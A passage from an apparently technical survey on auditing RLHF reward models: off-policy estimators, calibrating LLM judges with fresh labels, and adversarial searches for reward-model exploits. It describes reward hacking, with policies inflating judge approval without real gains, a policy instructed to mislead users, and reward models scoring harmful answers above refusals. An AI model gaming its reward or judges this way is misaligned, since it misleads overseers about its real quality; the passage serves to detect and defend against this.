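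π(favourite|x) / (sum of π(a|x) over the responses a in S)

If people rank all seven candidates, every policy produces the same set, so every weight is 1. This gives two more estimators, SetIPS and SetDR.

Bhargava and colleagues' proof that SetIPS is unbiased holds in general only when the list contains every candidate. Suppose a policy gives three candidates probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, and draws two of them one at a time without repeats. People always prefer the likeliest candidate and are indifferent between the other two. The policy puts the preferred response of the two first 81% of the time, but the set formula averages 88%. This estimate is too high because the formula treats the policy's first choice as a choice between the two listed responses, when the policy chose from all three. SetDR has the same problem. The bias may still be worth accepting if the estimators reduce variance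 enough, and the experiments suggest that they often do.

### Tests with seven candidates

Bhargava and colleagues first created artificial problems with seven candidate responses per prompt. They described each prompt and response with random features and gave simulated people a known preference rule. In each run, they evaluated five policies, each a random variation on the old one, and they averaged the results over 50 runs.

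When the reward model used the right features, SetDR was the most accurate and the ordinary doubly robust estimator came second. IPS was the worst when people ranked all seven responses. As the researchers added more random noise to the reward model's features, the direct method became less accurate than the IPS estimators, while the doubly robust estimators lost less accuracy. In a separate test of how well the estimators ranked policies, SetDR was always among the best, as was the direct method when its features were right.

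These tests probably make the direct method look more accurate than it would be in RLHF. The evaluated policies were random variations, whereas RLHF selects a policy because the reward model scores it highly. Unlike random feature noise, the errors that training exploits tend to inflate the new policy's estimated approval.

The other test used 500 prompts from Nectar, a dataset with seven responses per prompt from various language models. Bhargava and colleagues calculated each response's probability under Phi-3, which served as the old policy, and under Llama 3. They evaluated mixtures of the two models, from pure Phi-3 to pure Llama 3. SetIPS was the most accurate when lists had more than two responses, followed by the two doubly robust estimators, which were almost identical. IPS was the worst at every list length. The direct method did well with two responses, but mainly because the two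 were usually about equally good, so always predicting 0.5 would have worked too.

A policy that chooses among seven fixed responses is much easier to evaluate than one that writes free text. If the old policy gives each candidate at least a 5% chance, no response can have a weight above 20, and the KL divergence for a single choice cannot exceed log 20, or about 3 nats. Free text has no such limit. A response's weight is the product of its token ratios, so an average shift of 0.033 nats per token, hard to notice in any one word, adds up to 10 nats over 300 tokens.

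The definition of value also stops being useful in free text, where each response is so improbable that drawing a list without repeats is almost the same as drawing each response independently. The first response is then no more likely than the others to be the favourite, so with lists of two, the value is about 50% for every policy, good or bad. With seven shared candidates, the value measures whether a policy ranks them as people do. An auditor of RLHF needs a different estimate, such as how often people prefer the new policy's response to the starting policy's.

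### How quickly the labels run out

A developer who audits its own training run can calculate both policies' probabilities, so the weights are exact and IPS is unbiased. The difficulty is variance. When a few judgements have enormous weights, they determine the estimate and the rest hardly count. The effective sample size measures this loss. For n labels it is approximately

n / (average of W² under the old policy)

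If all the weights are 1, every label counts fully. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) describes as well known the link between this quantity and the chi-squared divergence, which is one less than the average of W². The average of W² is also the square of C, the coverage coefficient that limits how misleading a reward model can be. So the same shift that makes the reward model untrustworthy also makes the old labels less useful for checking it.

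A short calculation relates the average of W² to KL divergence:

1. Since π₀ · W = π, the average of W² under the old policy equals the average of W under the new one.
2. W equals exp(log W), and the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. This is Jensen's inequality.
3. The average of log W under the new policy is the KL divergence, so the average of W² is at least exp(KL).

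The effective sample size is therefore at most n · exp(−KL). *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) gives the same inequality and notes that the gap between its two sides can be arbitrarily large. The table shows the best case for 100,000 labels, along with the 95% margin of error for an approval rate near 50%.

| KL (nats) | Effective labels, at most | Margin of error, at best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36,800 | ±0.5 points |
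| 2 | 13,500 | ±0.8 points |
| 4 | 1,830 | ±2.3 points |
| 6 | 248 | ±6 points |
| 8 | 34 | ±17 points |
| 10 | 4.5 | ±46 points |

At a KL of 10 nats, 100,000 labels give fewer than five effective labels. Best-of-n sampling comes close to this limit. The earlier formula for its C gives 3.3 effective labels for best-of-60,000, which has a KL of about 10 nats. Other policies can leave far fewer at the same KL. If log W is normally distributed, the average of W² is exp(2 · KL), so 100,000 labels give 34 effective labels at 4 nats and less than one at 6.

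Effective sample size can be too pessimistic because squaring the weights exaggerates very large ones that rarely occur. In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) avoid this by studying the typical size of the error. They prove that when log W stays close to its average under the new policy, importance sampling needs roughly exp(KL) samples and can fail badly with far fewer. At a KL of 10 nats, this threshold is about 22,000 labels, and useful precision takes many more.

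#### Compared with the onset of over-optimisation

In the earlier illustration of the best-of-n curve from Gao and colleagues, true quality peaked at a KL divergence of 6.25 nats. At that divergence, 100,000 old labels are worth at most 193 new ones, which gives the approval estimate a margin of error of about 7 points. Reinforcement learning would leave even fewer, because its peak comes at a higher KL divergence. True quality is also nearly flat around its peak, so an auditor would have to detect a small change with a very imprecise estimate.

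The comparison data may stop supporting improvement at about the same point that the audit runs short of effective labels. By Aouad and colleagues' bound, if 1% of responses are relevant to a given prompt, 100,000 comparisons support improvement up to about 7.6 nats. At that point, an auditor who reuses those comparisons as labels would have at most 50 effective labels.

The decline can also be sudden, because without a penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. If a policy moves 1 nat in the first 100 steps, it will have moved about 9 by step 300, and the limit on effective labels will have fallen from 36,800 to 12. Off-policy evaluation is therefore best suited to early checkpoints and tightly constrained runs. A developer can check the KL divergence beforehand to see whether the estimate could be precise enough to be useful.

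### When the correction disappears

The doubly robust estimator can fail in a particularly misleading way. In the flattering policy example, if only one in 10,000 of the old policy's responses had been flattering, the KL divergence would be 6.9 nats, and there would be a 90% chance that 1,000 old labels included no flattering answers. Because the reward model is right about plain answers, the correction would then be close to zero and the estimate would be 86%, as with the direct method, although the true figure would still be 46%.

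If the old data include one flattering answer, its weight is 8,000, and the estimate is about 166% if the person approved and −634% if not. These errors cancel out on average over many datasets, so the estimator is unbiased, but an auditor has only one dataset. In *OTROPE*, Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) prove more generally that when the weights in a sample are usually close to zero, the doubly robust estimator usually keeps nearly all of the direct method's error, and its variance comes from rare, very large weights.

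Common diagnostics may not reveal the problem. In the 90% case, all 1,000 weights are 0.2, so the effective sample size calculated from the data is 1,000, the maximum. Landesberg and Narayan's *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports that importance weighting failed on open-ended prompts even though effective sample size exceeded 90%. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the estimated variance is also unreliable. In one of their examples, it stayed fairly small for up to a million samples, although the actual error was large. They propose measuring the largest weight's share of the total weight, with a threshold such as 1%, but acknowledge that this also fails when a rare outcome with a huge weight is missing from the sample.

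The average weight is more informative here. It should be close to 1, but in the 90% case it is 0.2, which means the old data contain almost nothing like 80% of the new policy's responses. An auditor can calculate this average without human judgements, and should not trust the doubly robust estimate when the average is far below 1.

### What the guarantees assume

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye et al., 2025) estimates how often people would prefer the new policy's response to the starting policy's, which is closer to what an audit needs. Both responses in each old comparison came from the starting policy, so the estimator treats each in turn as a stand-in for the new policy's response and adds a weighted correction to a preference model's prediction. The estimate converges to the true win rate if either the preference model or the starting policy's probabilities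 are correct. When both are slightly wrong, the bias depends on the product of their errors, so two 10% errors contribute bias on the order of 1%.

The researchers tested this on a policy trained to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier in place of human raters. The policy's true win rate was 68.1%. They replaced the preference model with random numbers, the starting policy with a model without the same fine-tuning, or both, and ran 500 simulations. The error remained large only when both were wrong, and it was close to zero at 1,500 comparisons when both were right.

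The guarantee assumes that the weights are bounded, but the bound can be any size. For free text it could be enormous, and the estimate would then need more data to converge than a developer could afford to collect. A developer auditing its own run already knows the starting policy's probabilities, so double robustness doesn't solve its main problem, which is how far the new policy has moved from the starting one. Xu and colleagues also train policies to maximise their estimate, while limiting extreme weights. This may produce better policies, but it makes the estimate another proxy reward, so it is no longer an independent check.

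*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses similar corrections to train the reward model itself. It proves that the corrections reduce the variance and error of a reward model too simple to represent people's preferences, provided the starting policy is known.

Stronger assumptions can make the distance between policies matter less. *Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2024) proves an error bound for a direct method based on neural networks. The proof assumes that people choose according to a softmax rule (the Bradley–Terry model extended to several options), that reward depends smoothly on a few underlying features, and that estimates of future reward are also smooth. The bound then depends on a restricted divergence, which counts a difference between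 policies only if it changes the average of a function in a limited class of mostly smooth functions. Two policies that word the same content differently can be close by this measure even if their KL divergence is large. Without the restriction, the measure would again be the average of W² minus 1. But a reward model that overrates flattery can also be smooth, and the bound doesn't show whether the true reward meets the assumptions.

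Another approach, from *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2023), is to estimate how much each step contributed to a single rating given at the end of an episode. Each contribution then needs only the weights up to that step, which reduces variance under certain conditions. The paper tests this on brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, tutoring and simulated questions about images, but not on policies that write free text.

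### Matching responses by meaning

Xiang and colleagues weight the old labelled responses without using probability ratios. They convert each prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then choose the weights that minimise the Wasserstein distance between the old responses and the new policy's, which is the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into the other. The estimate is the judges' average score for the new responses, plus the weighted average gap between human and judge scores on the old ones. The weights add up to 1, so this correction cannot shrink to zero merely because the exact wording is new.

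The researchers tested the method on human preferences from Chatbot Arena and on RewardBench 2, using responses from some models to estimate the win rates of others. With a weighted combination of small judges, the results were:

| Evaluated model | Importance weighting | Doubly robust | Matching by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 41 points | 8.8 points | 4.9 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27 points | 6.5 points | 1.0 points |
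| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27 points | 12.5 points | 10.3 points |

The figures are average errors in the estimated win rate. The first two methods were at a disadvantage because the models' probabilities were unavailable, so Xiang and colleagues had to estimate the ratios with a classifier. With simpler embeddings based on word counts, the doubly robust estimator matched or slightly beat the new method in two of four comparisons on Chatbot Arena.

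Matching by meaning works only if the old responses include some close in meaning to each new one, and if judges make similar errors on responses with similar meanings. Exploitation can violate both conditions. A policy may write responses unlike any that people labelled, or it may find a small change, such as adding a confident false citation, that barely moves the embedding but greatly increases the judge's error. None of the evaluated models had trained against the judges used in the test, so the results do not show how the method would perform on a policy that had learned to exploit those judges.

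## Checking automatic scores against fresh labels

Old labels become less useful as a policy moves away from the responses that people judged, but a developer can sample new responses from the current policy. Sampling costs much less than trusted judgement, so the developer can score all the new responses automatically and pay trusted raters to label only a few. Those labels show how reliable the automatic scores are for this policy. This method doesn't use probability ratios, so its precision doesn't collapse as KL divergence grows.

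### Fitting a map and testing it

Landesberg and Narayan developed the most thoroughly documented version, Causal Judge Evaluation (CJE), in December 2025. It has three steps:

1. Label a random sample of the starting policy's responses, and fit a function f that converts a judge's score S into a prediction of the trusted label Y.
2. Have the judge score many responses from the new policy, and average f(S).
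3. Label a few of the new policy's responses, and test whether the average residual, Y − f(S), is zero.

The first step uses isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting function that never decreases. If judge scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 go with labels of 0.3, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8, the middle two labels are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average, 0.55. Landesberg and Narayan recommend first combining the judge's score with the response's length, because judges often overrate long answers.

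The third step relies on an identity that holds for any policy:

average of Y = average of f(S) + average of (Y − f(S))

The estimate from step 2 is therefore right on average exactly when the residuals average zero. A t-test checks this by dividing the average residual by its standard error. If a policy fails the test, the developer can recalibrate with labels from that policy or decline to report a value for it.

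In the off-policy example, people approved of 70% of plain answers and 40% of flattering ones. Suppose the judge scores flattering answers higher. A function that never decreases cannot assign a lower approval rate to higher-scoring answers, so it assigns both kinds the starting policy's average, 0.67. The estimate for the flattering policy is therefore also 0.67, but people would approve of only 46% of its responses. About 45 labels would usually be enough to detect the average residual of −0.21.

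Calibration improves the measurement but does not fix the judge. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) applied the same kind of calibration to five judges. Correlation with the trusted scores rose by about 23% on average, yet best-of-n selection hardly changed. Because the calibration function never decreases, whichever response the judge ranks first stays first or ties. A policy trained on the calibrated score could still use the old exploits.

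### The benchmark

Landesberg and Narayan tested CJE on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Five policies answered every prompt: Llama 3.3 70B, the same model with another random seed, the same model with an unusual system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a version told to confuse and mislead the user. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, supplied the trusted labels. The researchers compared 13 estimators, varying the number of prompts from 500 to about 5,000 and the share with labels from 5% to 100%. They ran each combination with 50 random seeds.

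| Method | Pairs of policies ranked correctly | Best policy identified | Typical error, 0–1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | 90.9% | 79.6% | 0.083 |
| Calibrated scores | 91.8% | 84.1% | 0.022 |
| Calibrated scores, with length | 94.4% | 89.5% | 0.026 |
| Doubly robust, with length and smoothed weights | 94.1% | 87.7% | 0.026 |
| Self-normalised importance weighting | 38.3% | 8.7% | 0.160 |
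| Importance weighting with smoothed weights | 47.1% | 19.0% | 0.025 |

(Self-normalised weighting rescales the weights so that they average 1. The error column leaves out the unhelpful policy.)

The 94% figure is only three points above the raw judge's 91%. Four of the ten pairs include the unhelpful policy, which should be easy to rank. If both methods got those four right, calibration with length raised accuracy on the other six from about 85% to 91%, a real but modest gain. In the most favourable setting, with all the prompts and labels for 5% of them, CJE ranked 99% of pairs correctly at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything.

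Calibration made a much bigger difference to the estimated values and their margins of error. The 95% confidence intervals calculated from raw judge scores contained the true value in none of the 50 seeds, because scoring more responses only narrows the interval around the wrong number. Calibrating but treating f as exact raised this coverage to only 15–52%, because f is estimated from a small sample. Coverage reached about 95% when the researchers added the average residual to the estimate and refitted f on 2,000 random resamples of the data. These figures also exclude the unhelpful policy, so they describe only policies for which the calibration carries over.

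#### Why reweighting old responses failed

Self-normalised weighting ranked pairs less accurately than guessing. The raw weights for the Llama 405B policy spanned about 130 orders of magnitude, and for every policy except the reseeded copy the effective sample size was below 1% of the data. Landesberg and Narayan then smoothed the weights by making them depend only on the judge's score. This raised the effective sample size to between 82% and 95%, but ranking accuracy was still 47%.

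An effective sample size of 95% means nearly all the weights are close to 1. The estimate is then close to the old policy's own average, whichever policy is being evaluated. Most policies were about equally good, so giving them all nearly the same value produced the small errors and useless rankings in the last row of the table.

Smoothing could not supply the missing data. The researchers defined a region containing 90% of a new policy's responses, based on how probable that policy found each token. Only 19–49% of the old policy's responses fell inside it for the three policies that really differed. If α and β are the shares of the new and old policies' responses in the region, the standard error of a weighted estimate is at least

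(σ · α/√(βn)) · √(1 + χ²)

where σ is the smallest standard deviation of the label for any response in the region, n is the number of old responses, and χ² measures how differently the two policies spread their responses within the region. Landesberg and Narayan emphasise that the old policy rarely visits the new one's typical responses. By their formula, though, this accounts for only part of the problem. With α = 0.9 and β between 0.19 and 0.49, poor coverage multiplies the standard error by 1.3 to 2.1, while they report total inflation of 24 to 61 times. Most of it presumably comes from the mismatch inside the region.

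The probabilities were also unreliable. The reseeded copy was the same policy, so all its weights should have been 1 and its raw effective sample size should have been 100%, but it was 26%. Recalculating probabilities through a commercial service introduced errors, and the researchers could not separate the effect of these errors from that of poor coverage. A developer auditing its own training run would avoid most of the errors but not the poor coverage.

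#### The policy that failed the test

Three of the four new policies passed the residual test. The unhelpful one failed with an average residual of −0.31, meaning the calibrated judge overrated it by almost a third of the scale. Landesberg and Narayan write that it was still ranked correctly because its corrected value, about 0.48, was well below the others' 0.75. But a corrected value of 0.48 implies an uncorrected one of about 0.79, which would have wrongly ranked the unhelpful policy first. That is hard to reconcile with 94% of pairs being ranked correctly.

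Detecting a deliberately misleading policy is also an easy test. The trusted label came from another model, and because GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 nano come from the same developer and used the same grading prompt, they may share errors that the residual test cannot detect. The benchmark shows that a cheap judge can be calibrated to an expensive one, which is useful but not evidence about human preferences.

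A smaller experiment used unit tests as the trusted label. GPT-4o mini judged programs written by several policies, including GPT-4o mini itself. Its own programs had an average residual of −0.065. They passed the tests 80.9% of the time, compared with 87.4% for the GPT-4o policy used for calibration. The bias was as large as this difference, so without fresh labels the two policies would have looked equally good.

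### How many labels the test needs

For an 80% chance of detecting an average bias δ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of labels is

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) · σ/δ)²

where σ is now the standard deviation of the residuals. With σ = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Average bias | Labels needed, roughly |
|---|---|
| 0.31 | 8 |
| 0.10 | 70 |
| 0.05 | 280 |
| 0.02 | 1,800 |
| 0.01 | 7,000 |

Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200 labels per policy. Under these assumptions, 50 labels can detect a bias of about 0.12, and 200 can detect one of about 0.06. A policy can therefore pass a check with 200 labels and still have a bias of several points.

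The average residual is a particularly poor way to find rare, severe errors. If the judge scores 1% of responses a full point too high, the mean shifts by only 0.01, and the test needs about 7,000 labels to detect it. But 300 random labels have a 95% chance of including at least one of those responses, and its residual of −1 would stand out when the standard deviation is 0.3. An auditor should therefore read the responses with the largest residuals as well as average the residuals.

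Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. If the judge overrates a fifth of responses by 0.20 and underrates the rest by 0.05, the average residual is zero. Landesberg and Narayan suggest testing the residuals separately within each tenth of the score range, which catches some of these cases but requires more labels.

Monitoring a training run requires repeating the test at each checkpoint, which makes a false alarm more likely. Ten independent checks at the 5% level have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Lowering the threshold to 0.5% reduces that chance to about 5%, but detecting a bias of 0.05 then takes about 480 labels per checkpoint instead of 280.

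Finding the point where over-optimisation begins is harder still. In the earlier best-of-n illustration, the true gain fell from 1.25 standard deviations at the peak to 1.16 at n = 60,000. Detecting a difference of this size between two policies with independent labels alone would take about 1,900 labels for each. Fresh labels are therefore much better for showing that a policy has become clearly worse than for identifying when the decline began.

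How to divide a budget depends on the prices. If the estimate's variance is roughly a/n + b/m for n judge scores and m labels, the best ratio is

m/n = √(b/a) · √(price of a score / price of a label)

In the benchmark, with 1,000 prompts and 50 labels, about 90% of the variance came from the calibration. The formula recommends labelling about 17% of the responses instead of 5%. If a label cost 1,000 times as much as a score, as careful human labelling might, the formula would recommend about 2%.

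### Policies trained against a judge

None of the policies in the CJE benchmark had been trained against its judge, so training had not pushed them to exploit the judge's mistakes. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) studied policies that were trained against their judge. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and was trained on those verdicts with DPO. Zhou suppressed the model's reasoning to keep its accuracy low, and checked its answers against the solutions.

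The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. Before training, the judge accepted about 96% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones. These rates are enough to calculate what an auditor would have concluded by calibrating the judge only once, before training.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 20.9% | 20.2% |
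| Judge's acceptance rate | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Estimate from the old calibration | 20.9% | 26.5% |
| Estimate from the old error rates | 20.9% | 92% |

The old calibration assigns each accepted answer a 28% chance of being correct and each rejected one a 3% chance. This removes most of the judge's overestimate, but the corrected scores still show an improvement where there was none.

The last row uses misclassification correction, which solves for the accuracy that would produce the observed acceptance rate:

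accuracy = (acceptance rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Misclassification correction has an advantage over CJE when the judge's error rates stay the same. Landesberg and Narayan varied the share of good responses in the calibration data from 30% to 70%, with about 51% in the test data. CJE's estimates were off by up to 0.14, while misclassification correction had a bias below 0.007. This matters in RLHF because successful training also changes the share of good responses. But exploitation changes the error rates. In Zhou's experiment, the false positive rate rose from 65% to 91%, and the correction produced a large increase in estimated accuracy that was not real. Neither method can safely replace fresh labels on the trained policy's responses.

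A residual test with such labels would look for a bias of about −0.06. Right-or-wrong labels are noisy, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 here, so the test would detect the bias only about 20% of the time with 50 labels and about 60% with 200. Detecting it 80% of the time would take more than 300 labels. CJE's recommended sample could easily miss a policy when the judge accepts 94% of its answers but only 20% are right. A developer who looked only at the raw gap between those two rates would notice the problem at once, but the gap was already 51 points before training, so its size alone is weak evidence of what training did.

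Inflation can vary between runs of the same experiment, so checking one run does not rule it out in another. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the judge's acceptance rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five random seeds, with no significant change in accuracy. The other two seeds showed no inflation.

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) report a more encouraging case. They calibrated a judge on 1,024 labelled answers from other models, froze it, and used its estimated probability that an answer was correct as the reward for a 1.7-billion-parameter policy. Over 100 training steps on competition mathematics, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below true accuracy, with no sign of exploitation. Accuracy on held-out problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as with rewards based on the answer key. However, the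 test was short, with only 100 steps and one random seed, and Agnihotri and Kapoor work for FuturixAI, which built the judge.

Their second experiment shows why a failed residual test doesn't prove exploitation. They trained a policy for 50 steps on problems that it mostly got wrong. The judge's average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of answers were correct, leaving a residual of −0.11. Yet the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted held steady at 9–10%, so the policy was not learning to exploit it. The judge had been calibrated on a mixture of easier and harder problems, and that calibration did not suit a set where 83% of answers were wrong. Comparing the starting and trained policies on the same prompts helps to distinguish exploitation from poor calibration, since only exploitation should make the judge's errors grow during training.

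Human labels can also reveal that a judge was unfit to supply rewards. *PROBE* (2026), a study of whether tool-using agents comply with policies, used a language-model judge for part of its training reward. Two of the researchers labelled 208 cases by hand and disagreed on one. In the remaining 207, the judge reported violations in 77% and the researchers in 20%. The judge raised 121 false alarms and missed 4 real violations. A couple of dozen labels collected before training would have revealed a discrepancy that large. The error was the opposite of exploitation, because the judge was mostly penalising behaviour that the researchers thought acceptable.

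All of this assumes accurate trusted labels, which human raters working under time pressure may not provide.

### Correcting the estimate instead of testing it

The residual test uses its labels to answer a yes-or-no question. Prediction-powered inference uses them to correct the estimate:

estimate = average of S over all responses + average of (Y − S) over the labelled ones

Both averages come from the policy being evaluated. If the labels are accurate and the auditor picked the labelled responses at random, the estimate is unbiased no matter how bad the judge is or how hard the policy has trained against it. A bad judge only makes the estimate less precise. CJE's formula for confidence intervals has the same structure, with f(S) in place of S. But prediction-powered inference needs labels from every policy, while CJE saves money by reusing one calibration for many policies and using a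 few labels to check that this is safe.

For an auditor watching for over-optimisation, correcting the estimate seems a better use of the same labels. With 200 labels and a residual standard deviation of 0.3, the correction has a margin of error of about ±0.04, which the auditor can report whether or not the average residual differs significantly from zero. Landesberg and Narayan prefer to withhold the estimate when a policy fails, because adding the average residual fixes only the mean. Their objection is fair if the developer wants to use individual scores, but over-optimisation is defined by the mean.

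A later version, PPI++, adjusts how much the predictions count, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) explains. It multiplies S by a factor λ in both averages. Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the original formula. With the best λ and a very large number of unlabelled responses, the variance is

(1 − ρ²) · Var(Y)/n

where ρ is the correlation between judge and label, and n is the number of labels. If ρ is 0.9, each label is worth about five. If ρ is 0.5, each is worth 1.33.

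Judges may be closer to the second case, or below it, when the label is a human preference. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 agreed with people's votes in 68.34% of comparisons between responses from 70 language models, excluding ties. If each side wins about half of the comparisons, that corresponds to a correlation of 0.37, so 1,000 human votes plus unlimited GPT-5.2 votes would be about as informative as 1,155 human votes. The paper proposes predicting which comparisons the model and people will agree on, and filtering the model's votes accordingly. On tasks with clear right answers, where judges are more accurate, they could reduce the number of human labels needed by much more.

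The guarantee also depends on how the auditor chooses which responses to label. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* points out that most versions of prediction-powered inference assume a sampling plan fixed in advance. An auditor hunting for exploits will want to label the most suspicious responses first, and a plain average of their residuals would make the policy look worse than it is. Weighting each labelled residual by the inverse of its chance of selection corrects this, as long as every response had some chance of being selected and the auditor recorded that chance.

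## Training an adversary to find exploits

Fresh labels reveal exploitation only after a policy has learned it. Before the main training run starts, a developer can look for exploits by training another language model, the adversary, to find bad responses that the reward model scores highly. Nobody has to guess in advance which feature the reward model overrates. The developer can then use the responses it finds to retrain the reward model or train a detector.

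Ordinary RLHF already contains such an adversary. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) describes RLHF as a two-player game. One player trains the reward model on all the human data so far. The other trains a policy to maximise that reward model, and so finds the model's biggest exploit. Nobody can calculate the reward model's true error, so people have to judge the policy's responses in every round.

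Some tasks avoid this difficulty because they have a ground truth. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a generator corrupts correct reasoning steps, and the ground truth determines whether a step is valid. Helpfulness and tone have no such ground truth. The methods developed for them replace most of the human judgement with a signal that is easier to obtain. These methods work only as well as that signal separates exploits from good responses.

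### Adv-RM: searching for disagreement

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used a second reward model as the signal. Their method, Adv-RM, trains an adversary to write responses that the target reward model r₁ scores highly and another reward model r₂ scores very low. With both sets of scores scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the adversary's reward is

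r₁(x, y) − λ·r₂(x, y), if r₁(x, y) > T(x)

and much lower otherwise. T(x) is the target's average score for the starting policy's responses to the same prompt, and the researchers tried values of λ from 8 to 12. With λ = 10, a response that scores 1.0 and 0.9 earns −8, while one that scores 0.5 and −1.0 earns 10.5. So the adversary gains most from responses that r₂ scores terribly, as long as r₁ still scores them above average. Bukharin and colleagues kept only the responses whose disagreement was more than 1.96 standard deviations above the starting policy's average.

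Researchers attacked three leading reward models, then asked four people whether the higher-scoring response in each pair was worse. The four did not know which method had produced each response. Two language models judged similar pairs.

| Target reward model | Successful attacks, by people | By DeepSeek-R1 | By Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
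| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

People judged only about 50 pairs per target, but the success rates are far higher than the 18–24% for a policy that had trained on the target for too long. The weaknesses differed by target. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the largest Nemotron to responses without punctuation. Attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other. In the middle row, Llama 405B recognised fewer than a third as many successful attacks as people did, which shows that using a model to decide which attacks succeeded can be misleading.

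Disagreement was informative only when it was extreme. In a simulation with a gold reward model, the correlation between disagreement and the gold score was −0.05 on the starting policy's responses and −0.70 on the adversary's. This supports using disagreement to search for bad responses, but not penalising every small disagreement during training.

To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired each of about 1,000 adversarial responses with an ordinary response that scored above average, and labelled the ordinary one as preferred. They added these pairs, which required no new human labels, to the original comparisons and retrained the model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

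Policies trained against the repaired reward model kept improving on the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as usual. In the simulation, the highest gold score rose only slightly, so the main benefit was a later and smaller decline. Two language models and a reward model scored the runs on real data, so there is no direct evidence that people would see the same benefit. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

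Using more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the resulting policies worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect this happened because the examples were too similar. They also acknowledge that Adv-RM can miss a response that every reward model overrates, a known weakness of ensembles.

The overtrained policies often wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting, whereas the adversary wrote gibberish. Adv-RM may therefore devote much of its search to faults that an ordinary training run would take a long time to reach, and miss subtler ones that the run would reach sooner.

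### REFORM: steering a response towards the wrong score

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, search without training an adversary by reinforcement learning. Their method, REFORM, writes a response one token at a time and uses the reward model's own scores to steer it. To find a good response that the reward model underrates, it starts with a policy trained to write good responses. At each step it considers the five most probable tokens and picks the one that minimises

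r(x, text so far) − α·log π(token)

REFORM looks for bad responses that the reward model overrates. It uses a policy trained on reversed preferences and picks the token that maximises r + α·log π, where the second term keeps the text fluent.

The policy that writes a response therefore determines its label. In one example, the prompt was a question about how to attack a financial institution. A refusal full of misspellings scored −1.2, while an answer that described an attack scored 2.1.

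Pathmanathan and Huang applied this to the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, because earlier work suggested that these pairs influence a reward model most. They kept the new responses whose scores contradicted their labels, which added 10% to the training data, and retrained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on the combined set.

The retrained model's accuracy fell less than the original's, on average, when a language model altered the test responses by adding length, repeating harmful phrases or misspelling words, though it did slightly worse with capitalised words. On unaltered responses, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. With 512 test pairs in each, drops this small could be due to chance. But when the researchers fine-tuned the existing reward model on the new pairs alone, accuracy fell to 51.5%, barely better than guessing.

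REFORM was best at finding good responses with low scores. For bad responses with high scores, which are the ones a policy exploits, it did no better than random edits or prompting a language model with a list of features. REFORM found more of these bad responses when it considered ten tokens at each step instead of five, but the text was less readable. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 checked whether the generated responses were good or bad. Gemini also rated policies trained against the retrained reward model as slightly less harmful. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest collecting human labels for the generated responses, and they do not claim that their reward model is robust in general.

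### Adversarial Reward Auditing

Adv-RM and REFORM use the exploits they find to correct the reward model. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead leaves the reward model unchanged and trains a detector to monitor it. In the first stage of the method, ARA, a policy called the Hacker looks for exploits while a classifier called the Auditor learns to recognise them. In the second stage, the Auditor reduces the reward for suspicious responses while the real policy trains.

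The Hacker starts as a copy of the policy that the developer intends to train. It maximises

average of [r(x, y) + λ·log A(h)] − β·KL

where h is the activation of the reward model's last hidden layer and A(h) is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the response is genuine. Beigi and colleagues set λ to 0.5 and β to 0.1. If the Auditor gives a response a 90% chance of being genuine, the Hacker loses 0.05 points, and if it gives a 10% chance, the Hacker loses 1.15. The KL term keeps the Hacker from writing nonsense that the real policy would be unlikely to write.

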